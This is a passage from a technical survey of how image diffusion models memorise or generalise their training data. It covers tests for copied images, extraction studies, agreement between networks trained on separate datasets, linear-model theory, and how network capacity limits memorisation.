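To find out when the failure matters, they generated images by following the exact velocity up to a time τ and the trained network from then on. The images were as new as those from the network alone when τ was 0.2 or less, but almost identical to training images, which the exact velocity reproduces, when τ was 0.4 or more. The network's errors therefore have to occur early, at noise levels above about σ = 1.5, to produce a new image.

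The result doesn't rule out other kinds of randomness in training. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) shows that keeping the learning rate well above zero can by itself prevent full memorisation, because the network never settles close enough to the exact minimiser.

### Testing for copies

Any measurement of copying depends on what counts as a copy. The most common test for small images compares a generated image x with its nearest and second-nearest training images, x₍₁₎ and x₍₂₎, and counts it as a copy if

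‖x − x₍₁₎‖ / ‖x − x₍₂₎‖ < 1/3.

Yoon and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to Gu and colleagues, the threshold of 1/3 agrees well with human judgement. The test is still in standard use, for example in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026).

The ratio is more reliable than a fixed distance because some images are close to many training images. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, found that with a strict limit on pixel distance, nearly all the supposed copies on CIFAR-10 were plain blue skies or green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it was about equally close to many others. A real copy was 0.07 from its original and more than 0.2 from almost every other training image.

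However, the ratio test misses copies of duplicated images. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, an exact copy is equally close to both, so the test counts it as new. Nasr and colleagues largely avoid this by comparing the nearest distance with the average distance to the 50 nearest training images. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* points out that the ratio test also doesn't count how many different images a model copies. A model that always returned the same photograph would therefore get the same score as one that returned the whole training set.

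Thresholds also vary between studies. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) compares squared distances, where a threshold of 1/3 corresponds to 1/9. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that memorisation has no unique definition and checks that its trends hold under stricter definitions.

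Since pixel distance misses slightly shifted copies, researchers compare large photographs in the feature space of SSCD, a network trained to detect copies. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) found a significant amount of copying among pairs with a similarity above 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. In *Finding DoRI* (2025), images generated from prompts known to trigger copying had an average similarity of 0.90 to their originals, against 0.17 for other prompts. Partial copies can fall between these two groups.

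*On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) instead proposes measuring memorisation by how much the model's probability density around a training image depends on whether that image was in the training set. This score did not correlate strongly with a nearest-neighbour measure. A model can rely heavily on an image without producing a close copy of it.

A model's copying rate also gives a rough lower bound on the error in its learned distribution. If near-copies of the training images are very rare under p but make up 5% of the model's output, the TV distance is at least about 0.05. A low copying rate doesn't imply a small error, since a model that produces only static has a copying rate of zero.

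### Rare copies in large models

Models trained on very large datasets still copy some training images. Nasr and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model trained on 160 million images. They generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, then looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly the same picture. Among the 175 million generated images, they found copies of 94 training images by pixel distance, or 109 when they also judged by eye. Most of these had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, although the search targeted duplicated images. Imagen, a larger model trained for longer on fewer images, copied 23 of the 1,000 images they tried and 3 of 500 unusual images that occurred only once.

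They also generated about a million images from 16 small models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recovered 1,280 different training images. That is about one for every 800 generated images, so someone who checks only a few hundred could easily find none.

*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) shows that a model can copy the duplicated part of its training set while still generalising on the rest. Copying duplicates isn't always a statistical error. If a hundred web pages use the same photograph with the same caption, the true distribution for that caption is concentrated on that photograph, so returning it is statistically correct, even if it causes privacy or copyright problems.

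Developers now try to remove duplicates before training. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) sorted images into 16,000 clusters by their SSCD features and kept one from each group of near-duplicates, which removed about 20% of the collection.

This doesn't catch images that share only a layout. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) found "template verbatims", generated images that match a training image except in one region, even in models trained on deduplicated data. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) traces many such copies to online shops that paste different designs onto the same product photograph. Yarkoni and colleagues tried 108 short product phrases on Stable Diffusion 1.4, without using its training data, and 43 produced at least one recognisable template. The prompt "blue Unisex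 T-Shirt" generated the face of a real person.

Their comparison with earlier work shows how much the count depends on the search:

| Study | Prompts or phrases tried | Images for each | Copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 350,000 | 500 | 109 |
| *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* | 9,000 | 1 | 170 |
| Webster | 30,000 | 500 | 153 |
| Yarkoni and colleagues | 108 | about 100 | 67 templates |

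None of these figures estimates how often an ordinary user gets a copy. Three of the studies chose their prompts to find copies, and *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* used random captions from the training data, not users' prompts. The last row also counts layouts, each of which can appear in many different images.

Yarkoni and colleagues found some copying in newer models too, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Midjourney 6.1, though less than in older ones. Some outputs blended parts of two or three training images, such as a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. Standard similarity measures can miss this kind of copying, so the researchers asked 70 people to compare generated images with possible sources, and the answers supported the researchers' own labels. Evidence on newer models is limited. According to *Finding DoRI*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was still the only model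 in 2025 with a comprehensive public list of prompts that trigger copying.

Ordinary sampling can also miss images that a model has stored. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) repeatedly added noise to an image and removed it with Stable Diffusion 1.4, without prompts. In one run, the image settled on a room with a yellow chair and stayed there for more than 2,000 cycles. The layout returned each time from almost pure noise, while details such as the pictures on the wall kept changing. The learned score therefore seems to pull samples toward some images much as the empirical score does, even though the model as a whole produces new images.

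Autoregressive image models can also copy training images. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, gave such models part of a training image and let them complete it. They recovered 698 training images from the 2.1-billion-parameter VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H. These numbers aren't comparable with the diffusion results, because a partial image is a much stronger hint than a caption.

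### Memorisation without copies

A model can process its training images differently from unseen ones without reproducing any of them. Kaiser and Kollmann call this structural memorisation, and measure it by comparing the denoising error on training and unseen images at the same noise level. In leading diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the error was lower on the training images. The gap grew with training time and model size, and shrank with dataset size. After enough training, the error on unseen images began to rise while the error on training images kept falling.

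The gap was largest at intermediate noise levels, as expected from the formula for f̂. At high noise, the best guess is close to the dataset's average for any input, so it makes little difference whether the image was in the training set. At low noise, the input already shows nearly all of the image. In between, memorising the training set helps the model identify a training image but not a new one.

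Kaiser and Kollmann also compared the model's predictions partway through generation with training images and unseen images, using the features of a separate vision network. With more training, the predictions' similarity to training images grew relative to their similarity to unseen ones. Their similarity to unseen images did not fall, so measuring only that similarity would not have revealed the growing bias towards the training set.

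## Tests of generalisation: new samples, agreeing models, correct distribution

When researchers say that a diffusion model generalises, they may mean that it doesn't copy its training images, that its output doesn't depend on which images it was trained on, or that it generates each kind of image as often as the true distribution does. These claims need separate evidence, because a model can pass every test for copying and still have learned the wrong distribution. Even two models that were trained on different photographs and turn the same noise into the same new face can both have the wrong distribution, for example if neither ever generates a face with glasses.

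### Novelty, fidelity and the gap in FID

Marion and Wu use "novelty" for the absence of copies and "fidelity" for closeness to the true distribution. Generalisation requires both. Pure static has perfect novelty but no fidelity, while a model that returns its training images scores well on many measures of fidelity despite having no novelty.

Comparing FID on training and test images does not give one measurement that covers both. In supervised learning, an overfitted model does better on its training data than on new data, so the gap between the two errors reveals overfitting. By analogy, images from a copying model should have a lower FID against the training set than against a test set of unseen photographs. In practice the two FIDs barely differ. By the triangle inequality, their square roots can differ by at most the square root of the FID between the training and test sets, which is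 small when both sets are large samples from the same distribution.

FID is the square of a distance, so let D be its square root. For any model q,

|D(q, training set) − D(q, test set)| ≤ D(training set, test set).

The right-hand side is the distance between two sets of real photographs and doesn't depend on the model. It is small when both sets are large, because the means and covariances that FID compares are nearly the same in any two large sets from the same source. A model that returned its entire training set would have the largest gap the inequality allows, since its D would be zero on the training set and equal to the right-hand side on the test set, but with large sets even that gap would be small.

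Marion and Wu saw this on CIFAR-10 in their run with 2,048 training images. FID against the training images and FID against the test images stayed almost equal throughout training, even as the network went from producing new images to producing copies. The same was true of the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares image features along one direction at a time. The inequality also explains how the copying model of Bertrand and colleagues could have a low FID on test images.

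The Wasserstein distance between whole images would expose a model that copies its training images, but it can't measure fidelity. The Gaussian example of Arora and colleagues showed that it would also put a perfect model far from the training set. The denoising loss on unseen images also reveals memorisation, but it is a poor guide to visual quality, so developers judge fidelity by FID instead. Marion and Wu conclude that none of the standard metrics they tracked properly separates novelty from fidelity.

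### Two networks with no training images in common

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested directly whether a model's output depends on its particular training images. They trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again, on CelebA faces at 80 by 80 pixels. Each network had 7.6 million parameters and had to infer the noise level from the image. Each made 1,000 passes through a training set of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 images.

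The first test compared the network's denoising error on training images with its error on unseen images. With one training image, the network denoised that image very well and everything else poorly. As the training set grew, the error generally rose on the training images and fell on unseen ones. At 100,000 images, the two errors matched at every noise level.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues next trained pairs of networks on subsets with no images in common. They gave both networks in a pair the same noise and compared the resulting faces by cosine similarity, which treats each image as a list of numbers and divides the inner product of the two lists by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if the images are the same up to an overall scale.

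With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced its own training images almost exactly, so the two outputs showed different people. At 1,000 images, the outputs still resembled training images but were distorted in places. At 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, which did not resemble any image in either training set. As the training set grew, the two networks' outputs became more similar to each other and less similar to their closest training images.

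The same transition occurred with photographs of bedrooms instead of faces at the same resolution, except that networks trained on 100 images stitched together patches from several training images. Two copies of a simpler convolutional network with 700,000 parameters, each trained on 20,000 bedroom images of 32 by 32 pixels, also generated nearly identical bedrooms.

The number of images needed therefore depends on the data, the resolution and the network. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also measured how many training images it took to bring the gap between training and test error below a fixed threshold. Larger images required more training images, but the number rose much less from 80 by 80 to 160 by 160 pixels than from 40 by 40 to 80 by 80. The networks also grew with the images, from 1.8 million parameters at 40 by 40 to 31 million at 160 by 160, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect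 of resolution.

Even at 100,000 images the agreement isn't perfect. In one example, the two networks followed similar paths for about the first half of the process, then produced visibly different faces.

### Which noise the networks have to share

The two networks in this experiment shared both their starting noise and the sequence of fresh noise that the sampler adds at every step, though accounts often mention only the starting noise. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, reran the original networks to separate the two effects. The average similarity was 0.91 with a shared sequence and 0.02 with different sequences. The starting noise hardly mattered. With a shared sequence, the similarity was 0.93 from the same starting noise and 0.89 from different starting noise.

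They also replaced one fifth of the noise sequence at a time. Changing the noise in the middle of the process altered the final face the most, and changing the first or last fifth had less effect. Early on, the networks' estimates look like an average face whatever the noise, and by the end the face is nearly settled.

The shared noise doesn't create the agreement by itself, since the networks trained on 100 images also received the same noise and produced different people. The bedroom test with 20,000 images used a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise after the start, and those networks agreed too. Emmerling and colleagues qualify the claim for the face sampler, which keeps adding noise after the start. With that sampler, the networks agree on how to turn the whole sequence of noise into a face, but the starting noise alone doesn't determine which face appears.

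A GAN or VAE could fail such a test even if it had learned the correct distribution. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, point out that these models turn a random Gaussian code into an image, and that rotating the code doesn't change its distribution. Two GANs could therefore learn exactly the same distribution but assign the same code to unrelated faces. In a diffusion model, the distribution determines which image each noise sample produces, because it determines the score at every noise level, and the score determines where the sampler goes.

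### Low variance, unknown bias

Kadkhodaie and colleagues interpret the agreement as vanishing variance, and they define generalisation as variance close to zero. Suppose we could train a network on many independent training sets of size n. Let f̄ be the average of the resulting denoisers, f_A and f_B two of them, and f* the best possible denoiser. For a given noisy image, the expected squared error of one network is

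E‖f_A − f*‖² = ‖f̄ − f*‖² + E‖f_A − f̄‖².

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over training sets. The second is the variance, which comes from the particular images each network saw. The expected squared difference between two networks is

E‖f_A − f_B‖² = 2 E‖f_A − f̄‖².

This is twice the variance, and f* has dropped out. Comparing two networks therefore can't detect an error they share.

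The denoising error that bounds the KL divergence includes both variance and squared bias. Even if the variance is zero, the bound still includes the squared bias summed over noise levels, which is unknown for photographs. Kadkhodaie and colleagues treat the visual quality of the generated faces as a sign of low bias but say it doesn't guarantee low bias. They evaluate bias only on synthetic images whose optimal denoiser is approximately known.

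The match between training and test error at 100,000 images shows that the network isn't overfitting. It doesn't show that the network has learned the correct distribution, because a network that blurred every face in the same way would also have matching errors.

### Agreement with small training sets

Agreement between networks doesn't always require much data, so it isn't a reliable sign that they have learned the correct distribution. Emmerling and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of only 500 butterfly photographs, for 50 passes each, and the networks produced highly similar images when given the same noise sequence. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), two networks trained on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces generated nearly identical images until memorisation began.

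The transition near 1,000 images in the original experiment therefore holds for networks trained for 1,000 passes, and shorter training shifts it. Agreement at small n also comes with lower fidelity. In Marion and Wu's experiments, the best fidelity a network reached before memorising improved steadily as the training set grew from 2,048 to 16,384 images.

Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, tracked how the agreement between networks changed during training. They compared 15 networks trained on separate sets of 1,024 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels. The networks' outputs grew more alike at first, then began to diverge well before the loss on unseen images reached its minimum. At that minimum, two networks could turn the same noise into clearly different faces, each with features of the nearest images in its network's training set.

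The standard copy test missed this almost completely, flagging fewer than one output in a thousand. These networks produced images that were new in the usual sense but still depended on which photographs were in the training set. Stopping at the lowest test loss is common practice, but a developer who needs to protect the privacy of the people in a dataset can't rely on it.

Networks can become more accurate even as they diverge from one another. Garnier-Brun and colleagues showed this using sequences of 16 symbols generated by an artificial grammar, for which they could compute the exact denoiser. The networks kept getting closer to the exact denoiser for a while after they had started to diverge. In the equations above, this means that the bias was falling faster than the variance was rising.

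They explain this by the order in which a network learns. Any sample of reasonable size contains the coarse structure, so every network learns the same version of it. Finer features are rarer, and what a network learns about them depends more on its own examples. They found a similar bias in a simple formula for the score that involves no training, so neural networks and their optimisers can't be the only cause.

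Even networks trained on 100,000 faces each disagree when there is little noise. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) replicated the main result of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, then found this disagreement by having the two networks denoise the same images at different noise levels. The generated faces can still look alike, because most of a face is already fixed by the time the noise is low. But the KL bound divides the excess denoising error by σ³, so small errors at low noise can add a lot to it.

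### How much follows from the mean and covariance

Two large random halves of a face dataset have nearly the same average face and covariance between pixels. Wang and colleagues show that this similarity alone produces much of the agreement between models trained on the two halves.

They trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers on two separate sets of 30,000 faces, at 32 by 32 pixels, and generated images with a deterministic sampler. The outputs were similar across both training sets and both architectures. They also resembled the output of a linear model, whose denoiser is

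f(y) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training images, and I is the identity matrix. This denoiser depends on nothing else in the training set, and the samples it generates follow a Gaussian distribution.

The linear models fitted to the two halves agreed even better than the networks did. Faces don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so the linear models were wrong despite agreeing almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues also deliberately split datasets so that the two parts had different means or variances, and networks trained on those parts agreed much less.

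For the linear model, they worked out what a finite training set does. In a direction where the data have variance λ, the ideal denoiser keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the image's deviation from the mean. On average over training sets, a denoiser fitted to n images behaves as if the noise variance were a larger number σ_eff², which solves

σ_eff² − σ² = (d/n) × σ_eff² × (average of λ/(λ + σ_eff²) over all d directions).

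If every direction has variance 1 and there are three times as many pixel values as images, a noise variance of 0.1 has the same effect as a variance of 2.15. The denoiser should keep 91% of the deviation from the mean but keeps only 32%. With too little data, a linear model therefore removes real detail along with the noise and pulls every image towards the average face.

This happens most at low noise and in directions where images vary little, which contain the fine detail. The theory also predicts how much two linear models will disagree. Their disagreement starts to shrink at small n in the directions of largest variance, but only at much larger n in the directions of small variance. Two models should thus agree on the shape of a face long before they agree on the texture of the skin, which fits the divergence at low noise.

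Wang and colleagues tested the theory on real networks, using training sets of 300 to 30,000 images. On faces of 64 by 64 pixels, U-Nets trained on 1,000 or fewer images mostly reproduced those images. With 3,000 or more, their outputs were no closer to their own training set than to a second training set. At 3,000, the generated faces looked like the average face, with smooth skin and backgrounds, as the theory predicts. By about 30,000, the variance of the generated images matched that of real images in every direction.

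By the usual tests, networks trained on between 3,000 and 30,000 images were no longer copying, but the faces they generated varied too little to fully match the data distribution.

The linear theory predicts where networks will disagree better than it predicts how much they will disagree. Across noise inputs, the predicted differences between U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the actual differences, which were much larger. Networks learn structure beyond the covariance, and the theory leaves out any disagreement that comes with it.

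### Agreement before the main factor is learned

Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, asked what agreement implies about the distribution. They chose a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

I + βuuᵀ,

where u is a direction of length 1. The data have variance 1 in every direction except u, where the variance is 1 + β. This direction represents the main hidden factor, such as the lighting in a set of photographs or the division of a social network into two communities.

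The generative model estimates the covariance from n samples and multiplies Gaussian noise by its square root. (Maillard and Goldt also allow for regularisation, which adds a small constant to every variance. The numbers below are for a model without it.) They track three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- Copying is the largest cosine similarity between a generated sample and any training sample, averaged over the noise.
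- Agreement is the average cosine similarity between the outputs of two models that were fitted to separate datasets and received the same noise.
- Recovery is the cosine similarity between the directions in which the two models generate the most variance. If both have found u, it is close to 1.

Copying equals 1 for a single training sample and then falls as √(2 log n / n), regardless of d, reaching about 0.30 at 100 samples. This is the least realistic part of the model, because U-Nets trained on 100 samples still copied almost exactly. A linear model fitted to several samples blends them and can't store each one separately.

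Agreement depends on the variances λ̂ that the fitted covariance assigns to its d principal directions. In truth nearly all of them equal 1, but sampling noise spreads them out. It also orients the two models' directions at random relative to each other, so the agreement is simply

(average of √λ̂)².

When n and d are large, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the distribution of λ̂, which depends only on n/d. The agreement therefore rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as n increases through values around d.

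Recovery behaves differently. It is zero until n/d exceeds β⁻², and above that threshold it equals

(β²n/d − 1) / (β²n/d + β).

For β = 0.5, the threshold is n = 4d. The formulas then give:

| n/d | Agreement between outputs | Recovery of the main factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

At n = 4d, two models already produce nearly the same output from the same noise, but the most important factor in the data, the direction u, is only just becoming detectable. Sampling noise makes some directions look more variable than they are. With four samples per dimension, the largest apparent variance that sampling noise alone produces is (1 + √(1/4))² = 2.25. The true variance along u is 1.5, but sampling noise inflates it to exactly 2.25 too, so u doesn't yet stand out from the spurious directions.

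Measuring agreement does not reveal the problem because u is only one of d directions. For an 80-by-80 image, it contributes about one part in 6,400 to the similarity. If images of that size followed this model with a weaker factor of β = 0.2, recovery would start at 160,000 samples. Two models trained on 100,000 samples each would have an agreement of 0.98, even though neither had learned anything about the factor.

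Maillard and Goldt connect agreement and recovery to different distances from the true distribution. The KL divergence per dimension falls as agreement rises. Recovery controls the maximum-sliced distance, which is measured along the single direction where the two distributions differ most. If β is large, the model may recover the factor before its outputs agree, so neither has to come first.

Agreement can also be high when the total KL divergence is large. By their lower bound, an agreement of 0.94 implies a KL divergence of at least 0.033 per dimension, or about 210 in total for an 80-by-80 image. The learned and true distributions would then hardly overlap, as measured by TV. Two linear models reach this agreement with about 26,000 samples, whereas learning an arbitrary Gaussian of that dimension to a TV error of 0.1 takes about 4 billion, ignoring constants. At least in this setting,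 the number of samples required grows in proportion to d for high agreement and to d² for a small TV error.

Most of the variance in photographs lies in broad patterns of light and dark. Even a small sample reveals these patterns, so two models agree on the leading direction from few samples. To remove this effect, Maillard and Goldt broke each image into waves of different frequencies and rescaled every wave to the same variance. They then compared the leading direction of the correlations that remained. As a control, they randomly shuffled the positions of the waves in each CelebA image, which destroys these correlations but preserves the spectrum. The new measure stayed near zero on the shuffled images, while the agreement between linear models was unaffected.

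On real CelebA images, the corrected measure rose sharply at a particular training-set size. Maillard and Goldt found the same rise in images generated by their own U-Nets and in those from Kadkhodaie and colleagues' original experiment. This supports the distinction between agreement and recovery in real networks, but it is not evidence that the original networks missed a major factor at 100,000 faces. The corrected measure also still covers only pairwise correlations, so two networks could pass it even if both left out the glasses.

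## Capacity: how large a training set a model can memorise

The formula for the empirical score contains every training image, so a network can reproduce that score only if it can store them all. The simplest explanation of why diffusion models generalise is that they are too small to do this. A network that can't store n separate images has to encode the data more compactly, which it could do by using the regularities the images share.

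Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize* that memorisation and generalisation are mutually exclusive in diffusion models. According to Gu and colleagues, the hypothesis was that a diffusion model generalises when it fails to memorise because the training set is large and the network comparatively narrow.

A model's capacity is the largest training set it can memorise when trained long enough. In experiments, capacity depends on the architecture, the labels and the training procedure as well as the number of parameters P, so we cannot calculate the critical training-set size n_c(P), at which copying stops, from P alone.

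### Measuring capacity on small photographs

Gu and colleagues measure capacity by what they call effective model memorisation, the largest training set size n at which at least 90% of a model's output is expected to be copies. They identify copies by the ratio test with a threshold of 1/3. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the 90%.

They trained U-Nets on subsets of CIFAR-10 for 40,000 passes, ten times the usual number, and generated 10,000 images from each. They recorded the highest copying rate at any point in training and interpolated between subset sizes to find the size at which this rate crossed 90%. They also switched off data augmentation, which would have made the count less exact. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that randomly mirroring the images increases the number of patterns a model is trained on.

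The basic network copied 92% of the time with 1,000 training images, 61% with 2,000 and 9% with 5,000. Its capacity was therefore about 1,000 images, though the decline was gradual, and a 50% cut-off would have given about 2,400.

Making the network 2.5 times as wide gave it 219 million parameters and raised its capacity to about 5,000 images. Extra depth helped much less. Capacity rose as the number of blocks at each resolution increased from two to six, but fell as more were added. With twelve blocks, a network of 138 million parameters could memorise only 1,000 to 2,000 images. The wide network had 1.6 times as many parameters as this deep one but at least 2.5 times the capacity.

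The network could memorise more images when they were smaller. Shrinking the photographs from 32 by 32 pixels to 16 by 16 raised the capacity fourfold, to just over 4,000 images, so the total number of pixels memorised stayed about the same. At 8 by 8 pixels the capacity was about 8,000 images, and the total fell by about half. Face photographs showed a similar pattern. The variety of the images had little effect, as the capacity was almost the same for ten kinds of object as for five.

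### Networks of similar size with different capacities

Switching the network from one standard encoding of the noise level to another noticeably reduced copying. On the same 1,000 images, the basic network copied more than 90% of the time, while a related architecture, NCSN++, copied only about 45% of the time. U-Nets have skip connections, which carry detail directly from early layers to late ones. Gu and colleagues found that a single skip connection at full resolution was enough to keep copying above 90%.

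Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can reduce copying without removing any parameters. With 1,000 training images, a strong penalty lowered the copying rate from 92% to 14% but raised FID from 8 to 41. Part of this rise occurred because FID was measured against the training images, which favours copies, but such a high FID also suggests that the network had become worse at generating images.

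Labels had the largest effect. These are the copying rates of the basic network when it also received a label with each image:

| Training images | No labels | True class labels | A unique label for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 61% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 56% | 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 17% | 38% | 99.6% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 23% | 99.7% |

Labels can increase copying even when they carry no information about the images. Ten random labels increased copying about as much as the ten true classes did. With 5,000 images and 1,000 random labels, the copying rate exceeded 90%.

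This happens because the empirical denoiser, given a label, averages only over the training images with that label. If every image has a unique label, the average contains one image, and the best denoiser returns that image whatever the noisy input looks like. The network then works as a lookup table from labels to images and no longer has to identify the image from its noisy version.

Gu and colleagues tried this with EDM, a model with about 56 million parameters that had produced no copies when they trained it on all of CIFAR-10. When trained without labels, it still produced no copies after 12,000 passes, but when each training image had a unique label, more than 65% of its outputs were copies.

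Captions can have the same effect in text-to-image models. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 photographs, it copied 22% of the time if all the photographs had the same caption and 47% if the captions named the type of object. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only small matrices added to the network, produced no copies at the lowest rank tested, so the number of trainable parameters matters as well as the size of the whole network. With 2,000 photographs, even full fine-tuning almost never led to copying.

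### When copying gives a lower loss than the true distribution

These measurements don't explain what makes a network switch from one kind of solution to the other. In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) proposed that the training loss determines this. A network too small to copy the whole training set could still copy part of it. If doing so gives a lower loss than the true distribution does, training should lead to memorisation.

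They tested the idea on data simple enough for both losses to have formulas. The data come from K equally likely Gaussians with widely separated centres, each with variance v in every direction. The model is a mixture of M Gaussians with learned centres and a learned shared variance. It can represent the true distribution when M is at least K, and it can copy the whole training set when M is at least n, by putting one component on each of the n training samples.

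Both losses are measured relative to the empirical denoiser, which has the lowest possible loss. The noise is low enough for the empirical denoiser to identify the training sample almost perfectly, so its error is close to zero.

First take the denoiser for the true distribution. It can tell which Gaussian a noisy sample came from but not which training sample it was. In each direction, an uncertainty of vσ²/(v + σ²) remains. Over d directions, its excess loss is

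d · vσ²/(v + σ²).

The partially memorising denoiser stores M of the n training samples and returns a weighted average of them. It makes almost no error on the samples it has stored. For any other sample, it returns some average of stored samples from the same Gaussian. The squared distance from a sample to the centre of its Gaussian is about dv, and to another single sample it is about 2dv. The excess loss is therefore

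C · (1 − M/n) · dv,

where C is between 1 and 2. The two losses are equal when

M/n = 1 − σ²/(C(v + σ²)).

For example, with v = σ = 1 and C = 2, copying gives the lower loss once the model can store 75% of the training set. At σ = 0.1 the model has to store 99.5%, because the true denoiser makes hardly any error at such low noise. Training averages over many noise levels, so the overall crossover depends on each level's weight. The dimension d and the number of Gaussians K both cancel out, so for any fixed weighting the crossover is a constant fraction of n.

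Buchanan and colleagues did not prove that training finds the solution with the lower loss. They tested it by training models of different sizes for many combinations of n, d and K, and recording the smallest M at which at least half of the generated samples were copies. This happened at about

M = (4/5)n.

The fitted formula predicted the switch to within one or two components on average, including for combinations left out of the fit.

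Buchanan and colleagues chose the weighting of the noise levels to match the observed switches, which makes that accuracy less impressive. The theory predicts that the crossover is proportional to n, but the fraction 4/5 comes from the fit. Under the weighting used in training, which emphasises low noise, the formula with v = 1 would put the crossover above 99.9% of n. Any theory in which each stored sample takes up a fixed share of the model would also predict proportionality. The experiments are good evidence for a sharp, predictable switch, but weaker evidence that comparing these two losses explains it.

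The same kind of switch appeared with synthetic images made by randomly colouring pictures of clothing. Ordinary networks have no components to count, so predictions for them rely on empirical scaling laws, such as those in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026).

### How large a network each score needs

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Ye et al., 2026) extended both parts of this argument to more general data and networks.

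Their first result is that, at any noise level, the training loss of the true score exceeds that of the empirical score by exactly the average squared difference between the two, measured on noised training images. For well-separated clusters, they prove that this gap is at least of order d/σ² at low noise, unless n is exponential in d. The formula of Buchanan and colleagues gives the same order. By Tweedie's formula, dividing their squared denoising error by σ⁴ gives a squared score error of dv/(σ²(v + σ²)), which is about d/σ² when the noise is low. A network that had learned the true score perfectly could therefore still lower its training loss by moving towards the empirical score, if it had the capacity.

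The second result concerns that capacity. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Ye and colleagues construct a network that approximates the empirical score with about n nonzero weights. For the true score of a density with smoothness s, their construction needs about

ε^(−d/(2s))

weights, where ε sets the squared error. This doesn't depend on n, so with enough data the true score should be the more compact of the two.

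Ye and colleagues' theorem does not establish their claim that representing the empirical score requires a network that grows with n. It gives only upper bounds on the network sizes needed for the true and empirical scores, so smaller networks might suffice. The bound for the true score is also exponential in d, and for a 32-by-32 image it gives the same 10^1024 weights as the worst-case theory. The network constructed for the empirical score of 100,000 images is far smaller. The true score of photographs can need a smaller network than the empirical score only if photographs have structure beyond smoothness.

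A calculation of slopes gives a better reason to expect the empirical score to be difficult. Between two training images, the empirical score has to switch from pointing at one to pointing at the other, and at low noise it does so very abruptly. If D is the smallest distance between any two training images and the noise is low enough, Ye and colleagues show that the steepest slope is at least

D²/(16σ⁴) − 1/σ².

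For D = 10 and σ = 0.1, this is about 62,000. The true score of a Gaussian with variance 1 has a slope below 1 at every noise level. (For data on a flat subspace, the true score also becomes steep, but only as 1/σ², which is 100 here.)

Weight decay limits how steep a network's output can be, which may be why it reduced copying so much in Gu and colleagues' experiments. On synthetic clusters, Ye and colleagues found that the right amount depends on the number of training samples. With 3,200 samples, moderate weight decay prevented copying and brought the learned distribution closer to the true one. With 10,000 samples, copying was already less likely, and strong weight decay only did harm.

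They also tested whether removing capacity from a trained network makes it copy less. They trained a diffusion transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removed the 20% of its attention heads that contributed least at low noise, and trained it a little more. As a control, they removed 20% of the heads at random.

| Network | Copying rate | FID | Recall (coverage of real images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 15.5 | 0.08 |
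| Least useful heads removed | 68.6% | 15.1 | 0.12 |
| Random heads removed | 66.9% | 17.1 | 0.09 |

Copying fell in both cases, as the capacity explanation predicts, but about two thirds of the generated images were still copies. Removing heads at random reduced copying slightly more than targeted removal did. The advantage of targeted removal was better coverage of real images without worsening FID, though precision fell from 0.39 to 0.33.

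### The number of noise draws per image

A network's size determines which functions it can represent, but whether it learns the empirical score also depends on training. George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, calculated how this depends on m, the number of times each training image appears with fresh noise.

George and colleagues use a network with two layers. The first computes r random features of the noisy input and stays fixed, so training adjusts only the r × d weights of the second. The data are Gaussian, and each noise level has its own network. Letting n, d and r grow together in fixed proportions gives exact formulas for the error on training data and on new data.

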